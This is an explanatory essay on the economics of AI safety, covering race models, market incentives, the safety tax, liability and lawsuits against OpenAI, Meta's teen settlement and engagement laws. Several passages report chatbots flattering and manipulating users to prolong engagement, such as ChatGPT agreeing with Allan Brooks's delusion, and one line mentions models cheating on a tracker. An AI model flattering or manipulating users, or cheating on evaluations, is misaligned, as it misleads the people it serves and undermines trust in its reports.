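*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

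Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s·e*. But with *n* teams it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

**s = µ / (e · n)**

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With *µ* at 1, the formula gives these results:

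| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. A higher *µ* makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase when all teams know every team's capability, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. With two teams and *e* and *µ* both at 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. But Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite later work in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

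Teams in this model choose their safety once and race to a single finish line, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and can react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two profit-maximising firms that can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Under one pattern of behaviour, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. So firms may slow down without a government forcing them to. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), however, firms in a model of this kind find a slow pace harder to sustain when they can hide their capabilities, because each firm's restraint depends on seeing what the other is doing. This differs from the one-off race,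 which secrecy made safer.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition itself makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to their opponent's previous choice. Armstrong and colleagues similarly predict that when teams know only their own capability, the weakest take the most risk. But participants in a game don't have a company's lawyers, customers or safety staff, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

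### When rivals are careless

Teams in the race model get no reward from customers for being safe, and nobody can sue them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, began with these missing incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that in most industries, customers pay more for safer products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. These incentives explain why drug companies don't cut safety to almost nothing, even though they also gain from being first to market.

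They expected all of these incentives to be weaker for AI, partly because customers have difficulty judging a model's safety and because harm falls on outsiders. They also noted that the developer itself may not know how its model will fail, and that a large disaster could cost more than the company can pay. Regulators may lack the expertise to write good rules, and companies can move abroad to avoid strict ones. If progress came in a sudden leap, lost sales and lawsuits would come too late to influence the developer.

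Competition can then create a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by being careless. The following profits for one company are invented:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company is careless | 12 | 4 |

Carelessness earns the company 2 more whatever its rival does. If both reason this way, each earns 4 instead of 10.

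Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that others will be careful, a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being the only careful company, a smaller gain from being the only careless one, and a worse result when everyone is careless. Public comparisons such as Gray Swan's tracker could reduce the gain from being the only careless company. Suppose they cause that company to lose customers worth 3, so that it earns 9 instead of 12. Being careful is then more profitable if a company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. A fine of 3 on any careless company would work better, because being careful would then be more profitable whatever the rival did.

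The argument depends on a real advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market later often do better, since they can learn from the leader's mistakes. To examine a bad case, Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. Real companies also compete with the same rivals repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round, although antitrust law may limit what they can agree to.

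### Computing prices and the safety tax

A developer that makes its system safer often gives up some money, speed or performance, which researchers call a safety tax. Anthropic's customers paid one when Fable 5 handed their harmless biology questions to a weaker model. Jensen and colleagues asked how the size of this tax affects a race between developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. They use two equations:

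- **p = B · Xₚ^β**, where *p* is performance and *Xₚ* is the computing spent on it.
- **s = A · Xₛ^α / p^θ**, where *s* is the odds that a developer avoids a disaster and *Xₛ* is the computing spent on safety.

*A* and *B* are constants, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. When the safety tax, *θ*, is high, each improvement in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. The tax can be negative, as it might be for self-driving cars if only safe ones performed well enough to sell. A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers, and a disaster harms every developer.

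If computing gets cheaper and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*), where *θ* is the safety tax. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. That chance rises to about 91% if the safety tax is 0.5 and falls to 86% if it is 2. Developers may also change how they divide their computing, but Jensen and colleagues' calculations for identical developers give the same threshold, with more expensive computing making everyone safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

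This condition is useful, but nobody knows whether AI development meets it. Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence on how safety improves with computing than on how performance does. The answer may also differ between, say, teaching a model to be polite and preventing it from helping with a cyberattack.

Jensen and colleagues find that a modest subsidy to a slightly more cautious developer often reduces safety, because its rival cuts corners to keep up. If a subsidy makes computing so cheap for one developer that nobody can compete with it, that developer can be very safe. This second result assumes that the prize has a fixed size. A developer that earned more from every improvement would keep spending on performance even without rivals. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically.

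### When errors cost the company money

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied smaller and more frequent failures. One provider sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers through lost reputation or a fine. Safety therefore saves the agency money. The decisions come in this order:

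1. The provider decides how much data to collect for safety training.
2. Each business negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each business decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The businesses decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

The cost of each unit that a business sells, including the cost of errors, is

**c = a + b / n^β**

Here *n* is the total amount of useful safety data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of errors with one unit of data, and *β* measures how quickly errors fall as data is added. If *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.2 and *β* is 1, the cost is 0.5 with one unit of data, 0.4 with two and 0.35 with four. Each additional unit reduces the cost by less than the one before.

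Suppose two firms compete in a market of size 1. The price each can charge is 1 minus its own sales minus *γ* times its rival's sales, where *γ* measures how similar the products are. Leaving the provider's fee aside, the most profitable amount for the first firm to sell is

**q₁ = (1 − c₁ − γ · q₂) / 2**

The same formula holds for the second firm with the numbers swapped. At these quantities, each firm's profit margin equals the amount it sells, so its profit is *q²*. With *γ* at 0.5 and both costs at 0.5, each firm sells 0.2 and earns 0.040. The table shows what happens when one or both cut their costs to 0.4, not counting what they pay for the data.

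| Costs | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| First firm 0.4, second firm 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.035 |
| Both 0.4 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

Before costs, a firm that invests alone gains 0.024, partly by taking business from its rival. If both invest, each gains only 0.018. If the data costs each firm 0.020, each does better by investing, whatever the other does. Both therefore invest, and each ends up with 0.038, slightly less than it had at the start. This is also a collective action problem, but here it makes the firms more careful than they would jointly choose to be.

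Customers gain about 0.026 in total because the price falls from 0.70 to 0.64 and they buy more. The two firms together lose about 0.005. Tsoy shows that two competing firms always invest less than would be best for firms and customers combined. With products this similar, firms would invest too much by that measure only if at least eight of them competed.

But more competition doesn't necessarily make each firm safer. Additional rivals reduce a firm's sales, and a firm that sells less saves less by reducing errors. With *γ* at 0.5 and *β* at 1, Tsoy's approximate formulas imply that each firm in a market of five aims for about 17% less safety data than each firm in a market of two. Rivalry leads firms to invest more than the level that would maximise their joint profit, but that level also falls as more firms enter.

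### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider's safety training helps every business that uses its model, but the provider gets only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider $6 million and save ten retailers $1 million each. If the provider can collect half of those savings through higher fees, it recovers only $5 million of its cost and loses $1 million. It therefore doesn't invest, even though the provider and retailers together would gain $4 million. The retailers would be willing to cover the shortfall as a group, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has decided what to spend.

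The provider can collect far less data than would maximise joint profit. In Tsoy's formulas, it collects a quarter of that amount if businesses pay a flat subscription, the provider captures half of the savings, and 100 units of its general data are worth only 10 units of a business's own data (a square-root relationship).

Too little investment by the provider doesn't always make the final product less safe. As long as the businesses add some data of their own, they make up exactly what the provider leaves out, but many of them end up paying for work that the provider could have done once. In practice, a small shop that writes a few lines of instructions for a chatbot probably can't do its own safety training. Where businesses can't fill the gap, the provider's underinvestment would mean more errors.

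In Tsoy's model, moving part of the businesses' existing liability for errors to the provider does not change how much anyone invests, because the provider raises its fees to match. Adding new liability can increase investment, but it also reduces profits, which weakens the incentive to invest.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reports a more worrying result about rules that cover only the business using the model. In the paper, a generalist builds an AI model and a specialist adapts it for sale. In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. The table applies the paper's formulas to an equal split of revenue.

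| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

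Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety level whatever the generalist does. The generalist therefore has an incentive to invest, because if it did less, the final product would be less safe and both companies would earn less. A rule that requires a final level of 0.49 removes this incentive, because the specialist must reach that level even if the generalist contributes nothing. The generalist stops investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A minimum of 0.38 reduces safety further, while a minimum below 0.375 has no effect.

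Regulating both companies can make both richer. Each would gain if both invested more in safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. Regulation can require both to invest more. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Weak rules don't backfire in Tsoy's model as they do in Laufer's, mainly because payment is agreed at a different time. Laufer's companies agree on their shares of revenue before either invests, so the generalist keeps its half even if it leaves all the work to the specialist. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, so it receives less if it leaves the business more work. If Laufer's generalist also negotiated a flat fee after investing, the weak rules in the table would no longer reduce safety. Tsoy's businesses also have a target for total safety, so when the provider does less, they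 do more even without a rule, whereas Laufer's specialist adds the same amount regardless.

Tsoy's order of events seems closer to ordinary sales of model access, since developers usually set a price once a model exists. Laufer's order fits a long-term partnership in which the companies fix their shares in advance. A regulator that doesn't know which kind of contract is common would be safer setting requirements for both companies than setting a weak requirement for the specialist alone. But in Tsoy's model, a very strict requirement may lead businesses to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

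### Catastrophes and engagement

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the businesses using the AI bear the losses from its errors. Armstrong's model of a race covers only disasters and leaves out customers' reactions to ordinary errors. The two results are therefore compatible. A developer could spend heavily on reducing everyday errors while neglecting unlikely disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

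None of these models allows a company to increase use by making its product worse for the user, as a flattering chatbot might. To add this to Tsoy's model, suppose flattery makes customers willing to pay 0.1 more for a firm's product. This affects profits exactly as cutting the firm's costs by 0.1 would. If only one firm flatters, it earns 0.064 and its rival's profit falls to 0.035. If both do, each earns 0.058. The competition that encouraged firms to reduce errors would encourage flattery just as strongly, and any harm to users would not count against the firms' profits.

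Flattery's effect on demand is uncertain. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports little evidence that market forces or users' choices push chatbots towards more distorting flattery. It also reports that talking to an AI made people more accurate on average when a question had a right answer, although flattery may do more damage in political or personal matters.

Tsoy considers harm to consumers that grows with the amount they use, but only when judging the outcome, not as something firms can profit from. Safety investment then has a hidden downside, because it makes the product cheaper and people use more of it. In the two-firm example, total use rises from 0.40 to 0.48. If each unit of use caused more than 0.27 of harm that no training could remove, the investment would leave society worse off, even though it reduced the firms' errors.

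The companies that Askell and colleagues describe would all prefer everyone to be careful, so they have a reason to cooperate. Flattery could also remove that reason. If it makes people use chatbots more overall, every company may earn more when all of them flatter, as in the two-firm example. An industry agreement to avoid flattery would then fail even if the companies trusted one another, because none of them would want it. If flattery only moved users from one chatbot to another, the companies would still have something to gain if they all avoided it.

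In Armstrong's race, a team has some reason to be careful because a disaster destroys its prize, but a company that harms its users may keep most of its profit. With two teams and *e* and *µ* both at 1, the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0 if the winner can keep a third of its prize after a bad outcome. Companies could therefore take less care to prevent gradual harm to users than to prevent a catastrophe, although the harm would be smaller.

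In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper computing improves safety when the safety tax is low. But it also makes long conversations less expensive to serve, so a company that charges a flat subscription would have less financial reason to discourage them. If heavy use is itself harmful, harm could then rise even when the safety tax is low.

Laufer's backfiring result depends on the generalist investing in safety voluntarily because safer products earn more. If less safe products earned more, the result might disappear, because the generalist would invest nothing and a weak rule for the specialist would have no voluntary effort to displace.

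## Do lawsuits and laws change what pays?

Legal pressure has changed how some companies treat children and teenagers. Its effect on how much chatbots flatter adults is less clear, because the main cases against OpenAI are still undecided and most of the new laws deal with reminders, crisis procedures or minors.

### How liability changes the profit formula

Liability moves harm from the externality into *h*, the part of expected harm that the company pays for. In the earlier example, a chatbot's flattery caused 80 cents of expected harm per user per month. On a flat plan where flattery raised renewals by seven percentage points, the company gained 40 cents before paying for any harm. The flattery would stop being profitable if courts made the company pay for more than half of the harm. In the version with advertising, the gain was 50 cents, so the company would have to pay for more than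 five-eighths.

Most harm never reaches court. If a chatbot takes a woman's side in a quarrel with her sister and the two lose touch, she will probably not connect the two events. If she does, she will have trouble proving that the quarrel would otherwise have ended well. Suppose one victim in 20 wins in court and each winner recovers exactly what they lost. The company then pays for 5% of the harm. To remove the profit from flattery on the flat plan, courts would have to award each winner ten times their loss.

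Deaths are more likely to reach court than harm from a chatbot's flattery, partly because the chat log preserves what the chatbot wrote. Lawsuits therefore give a company a stronger reason to make its chatbot recognise suicidal users than to stop it flattering everyone else.

Even a large number of death and injury claims might cost OpenAI little per user. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gives an unofficial count of about 80 such claims and state suits in the United States. If OpenAI paid $10 million in each, the total would be $800 million, or about 1.6% of its annual revenue at the late 2026 rate. Spread over one year, that is less than 6 cents a month per weekly user.

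### The suits against OpenAI

The private cases are mostly in California. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen there before adding four more on 14 October 2026. The state's courts have combined many of the cases into one coordinated proceeding, No. 5431.

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant. Eleven days later, New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena demands records on sycophancy and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. Law360's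 *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas sued later that month, calling ChatGPT addictive to children.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not, and they cite engagement as the reason. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependence. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion so that people, including minors, would use it for longer.

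Consumer protection law avoids some of the difficulty of proving what caused a harm. Under the Florida statute, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, so the state can win on that claim without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The penalties can also be much larger than private awards. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a maximum of $10,000 for each wilful violation and says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of two million users, the maximum penalty would be $20 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue in 2025. But it could also count far fewer violations or impose a much smaller penalty.

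Florida adds claims of negligence and gross negligence, and accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. It also asks the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation.

In September a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). That injunction could cost OpenAI far more than a fine, because a developer that can't release new models will lose customers to rivals.

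In its public reply to the eight states, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI said that no system can be perfect and that it has parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers that many other products lack. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. The timing suggests that the lawsuit had some effect, but OpenAI may already have been working on the controls.

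OpenAI's legal defence is clearest in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The shooter had asked ChatGPT about guns and busy times on campus. OpenAI argues that a chatbot company isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company also says it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to warn anyone.

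The argument about products matters because someone injured by a defective product can often win without proving that the maker was careless. The shooting cases also matter for misuse risk more broadly, because customers rarely pay to protect strangers, and liability could give companies a financial reason to protect them. But these are also the cases where OpenAI can most plausibly blame someone else.

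### What Florida cites as evidence

Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking regardless of the truth, because longer use provides training data, leads users to buy more expensive subscriptions and raises the company's market value. OpenAI could point out in its defence that longer conversations on a flat-rate plan cost it money unless they lead users to buy subscriptions.

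Florida's best example is Allan Brooks, who bought a paid subscription immediately after ChatGPT told him he needed one to develop his imaginary mathematical theory. Florida also cites Adler's finding that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Brooks's experience shows that a delusion can bring in revenue, but not that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to produce delusions.

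Florida's broader evidence is weaker. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio means little unless we know how often "yes" was correct. Florida also relies on the month-long study of heavy ChatGPT use and loneliness, which found only a correlation between them.

Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and links it to the deaths and delusions of several users. The admission concerned the short-lived update of late April 2025. Raine had died earlier that month, so the update can't explain his death, and Brooks's delusion developed in May. However, Altman said the version before the update was also too sycophantic.

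In its factual allegations, Florida does not mention the evidence most relevant to OpenAI's motives, namely the reports that test users returned more often to the flattering version and that managers later set a target for daily active users. It also cites no A/B test results or retention data. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists records that investigators could request, including tests of how flattery affects retention and paid conversions and documents showing whether executives' pay depends on user growth or daily messages. If the subpoena or the lawsuits produce such records, they could show whether OpenAI knew that a harmful behaviour was profitable, which the studies Florida cites can't show.

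### Meta's settlement over teenagers

The states' claims against OpenAI resemble those they brought against Meta, which they accused of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the danger and collecting children's data illegally. Meta settled with nearly all the states on 26 August 2026, eight days into a trial, while denying wrongdoing. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

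- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block on use between midnight and 6am, which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default
- no display of the number of likes, and an option to turn off the personalised feed

Meta must also estimate users' ages and pay for an independent auditor. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) note in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding. One expert they interviewed expected the auditor's reports to remain confidential, which would prevent parents from judging the results.

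China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reported on 28 August that a judge had approved the settlement, while Fortune (2026) wrote the same day that it still needed a judge's approval.

Meta will pay between $12.19 billion and $17.21 billion over ten years to settle US states' suit over teen social media addiction, according to the advertising news site PPC Land. Texas has a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. The guaranteed part of the main settlement is about $1.2 billion a year, which is 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion but would have been about 9% of OpenAI's. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports that Florida, which did not join, called the settlement "peanuts". Meta's shares rose 2.3% after the announcement, according to Techopedia, perhaps because the states had argued that penalties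 could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

The guaranteed payment does little to change Meta's incentives, because Meta owes it whether teenagers use Instagram more or less next year. It matters mainly as a warning of what future suits could cost. The limits on use change the incentives directly, because a design that makes teenagers want a third hour a day earns Meta nothing unless a parent lifts the limit.

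About $5 billion of Meta's maximum payment depends on its competitors. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions, Meta must pay this amount and reduce its own daily limit to one hour. Yet Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join. Platformer compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company loses teenagers' time if it is the only one to restrict them. Meta may value equal restrictions at more than $5 billion, or it may expect its rivals to refuse and want credit for asking. The rivals would also have to pay, and AEI, a think tank, describes their choice as either paying about $5.3 billion and changing their products or facing lawsuits.

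Chatbots do not have to adopt the limits, so teenagers who spend less time on Instagram could spend more with chatbots. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get five to seven years to work out how to protect children, as social media companies did.

### Character.AI gives up open-ended chat with minors

Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, has given up more engagement under legal pressure than any other AI company is known to have. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its characters. Other families also sued. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

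In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. It offered them other features, such as making videos and stories. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

The company said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, and its chief executive expected to lose some of them. It does not appear to have published figures on minors' use before and after the change. The decision could have made financial sense. If, hypothetically, the app had two million users under 18 and earned 50 cents a month from each, it would give up at most $12 million a year. A few large settlements could cost more than that, and the risk of further lawsuits could frighten investors. But regulators and members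 of Congress were also pressing the company, so we can't tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

Changing the product did not end the company's legal trouble. Kentucky sued it in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. A company that removes a harmful feature can still have to pay for the harm the feature already caused, but removing it stops that liability from growing.

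### Rules aimed at engagement

Legislators can also restrict engagement before anyone gets hurt. The table shows which terms of the profit formula each rule changes: the chance of renewal (*s*), the number of messages (*m*), the revenue per message (*r*) or the harm the company pays for (*h*).

| Rule | Main requirements | Terms it changes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Crisis procedures; reminders to known minors every three hours to take a break; injured users can sue | Mainly *h*, and *m* slightly |
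| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Crisis procedures; reminders every three hours that the companion isn't human; fines of up to $15,000 a day | *h*, and *m* slightly |
| Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026 | Ban on manipulative techniques that prolong minors' emotional relationships with a chatbot | *m* and *s* for minors, and *h* |
| China's rules on humanlike AI, as drafted in December 2025 | Reminders after two hours; an easy exit; no design aimed at dependence | *m* and *s* |
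| Proposed US ban on chatbot advertising to minors | No advertising revenue from minors | *r* for minors |

Reminders every three hours will reach few people, because nobody in the month-long ChatGPT study averaged half an hour a day. The reminders would reach people like Brooks, who need them most, but someone who believes the fate of the world depends on the conversation may ignore them.

The right to sue in SB 243 is probably more important. Someone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. They still have to show an injury, but a modest one can now be worth taking to court. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a restriction on unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use.

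New York's fines don't grow with the number of users. At $15,000 a day, a year of violations would cost about $5.5 million. That is about 0.04% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but it could close a small companion app.

Washington's law addresses behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, such as making users feel guilty when they say goodbye. It may do less about the more effective "one more thing" reply. Rules that list specific tactics encourage companies to look for unlisted ones, or to let training produce them.

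China's draft is broader, but a ban on designing for dependence is hard to enforce when training produces the behaviour unintentionally, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. A regulator could avoid arguments about intent by requiring companies to measure dependence and publish the results.

A ban on advertising to minors would set *r* to zero for those on a free tier, so their extra messages would only cost the company money. OpenAI says it already doesn't show ads to minors, so a law would mainly restrict its rivals and prevent OpenAI from reversing that policy. A company might respond by giving minors fewer messages or a weaker model.

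### Objections to liability and restrictions

OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment in the shooting cases. One victim's widow replied that free speech can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The free speech concern is serious, because a government that can punish a chatbot for agreeing too readily may also punish it for agreeing with people the government dislikes. China's draft rules combine limits on emotional dependence with bans on content that harms the nation's honour or spreads rumours. The objection is much weaker against time limits, which apply whatever the chatbot says, and against rules on false advertising about safety, which has little constitutional protection. A ban on "excessive praise" is harder to defend, since officials would have to judge the content of each answer.

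Liability can also make companies too cautious, because they pay for harm but don't collect all the benefits. Suppose emotional conversations are worth $5 a month to the average user, cause $1 of expected harm, and earn the company 50 cents. If the company has to pay for all the harm and can't raise its price, it will end these conversations, even though they do the average user $4 more good than harm. Some of the Americans whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had nobody else to talk to, and they can't sue a company because its chatbot refuses to have these conversations. Character.AI's restriction applied to every minor, including those who hadn't been harmed.

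Rules for minors affect adults too, because companies have to work out who is a minor. Suppose 10% of users are under 18 and an age check correctly classifies 95% of minors and 95% of adults. Out of 100 users, it would restrict 9 or 10 minors and 4 or 5 adults, so about a third of the people restricted would be adults. Those adults could show identification, but they would be giving it to a company that also holds their private conversations.

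Small firms object that compliance costs favour large ones. If age checks, crisis procedures and legal advice cost $1 million a year, a start-up with 100,000 users pays $10 per user, while OpenAI pays less than a tenth of a cent. This is a good reason to provide cheap standard tools and simple reporting, but not to exempt small firms altogether. A company with $5 million in assets can't pay a $50 million judgment, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it would deter OpenAI. Small companion apps can also be among the products that put the most emotional pressure on users.

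## Can a company bind itself to put safety first?

A promise binds a company when breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose a company could earn $100 million by breaking a safety promise, with a one-in-five chance of being caught by someone with the power to punish it. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million for the company to lose money on average by breaking the promise. Many of AI companies' safety promises carry no penalty beyond bad publicity, so whether they are kept depends on the convictions of whoever runs the company at the time.

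### How to test a stated aim

In its August 2025 post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it wants to help people use their attention well, not to hold it. Its one test was whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. The test is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the result. The post is also loose enough to allow the target for daily active users in the internal memo of October 2025.

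To get better measurements, OpenAI could ask a sample of users a week later whether an answer had helped them, after telling them how often the chatbot agrees with people. It could also publish separate results for the heaviest 1% of users, whose problems an average would hide. The most informative measure would be a record of the decisions in which its measures conflicted. Suppose that in one year, 20 proposed changes made users better off by the company's own tests but reduced return visits. If OpenAI released 18 of them, its stated aim would clearly be guiding its decisions, whereas releasing only two would suggest that the aim had little influence on them. OpenAI does not appear to have published anything like this.

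Pay matters too, because staff may do what earns them a bonus even when it conflicts with a commitment in a company blog post. Georgetown Law suggests asking about executives' pay and whether performance reviews take sycophancy into account. There seems to be no public answer to either question for any leading AI company. The 2025 memo shows that usage was a company goal, but not that anyone's bonus depended on it.

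Stock market listings should partly show whether AI companies reward executives for increasing usage, since large listed American companies have to explain how they pay their top executives. The filings won't cover the product manager who chooses between two versions of a chatbot. Even without a usage bonus, a manager with $3 million in shares gains $150,000 if user growth lifts the price by 5%.

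### Public benefit corporations and their boards

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people its conduct affects. This protects directors who give up some profit for safety, but it doesn't require them to do so, because the law doesn't specify how much weight each of these should get.

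OpenAI is also controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, under an arrangement it settled with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The agreement with California requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release. On paper this is much stronger than the ordinary duty to balance, though it is unclear whether a flattering chatbot would count as a safety issue.

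Critics doubt that the people in charge will use these powers. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the agreement, notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. The agreement required a second foundation director who isn't on the business's board, and OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Any majority of the foundation's board still includes at least four directors who also serve on the business's board. The campaigners add that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years. That is weaker evidence, since the staff may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company.

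The other director who sits only on the foundation's board is Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee when OpenAI signed the agreement. He also co-founded Gray Swan, whose tracker showed that OpenAI's model cheated least. One of the few people with independent authority over OpenAI therefore also helps run a company that grades it, though this is no reason to reject the score.

Anthropic gave a similar role to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. This avoids the overlap between OpenAI's boards, but the trustees have only indirect power. They can replace directors who neglect safety, but doing so is a slow way to stop a particular release.

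The table shows who outside management can enforce each commitment.

| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stated aims on engagement | Consumer protection authorities, if the statements mislead people | Few decisions would clearly break them |
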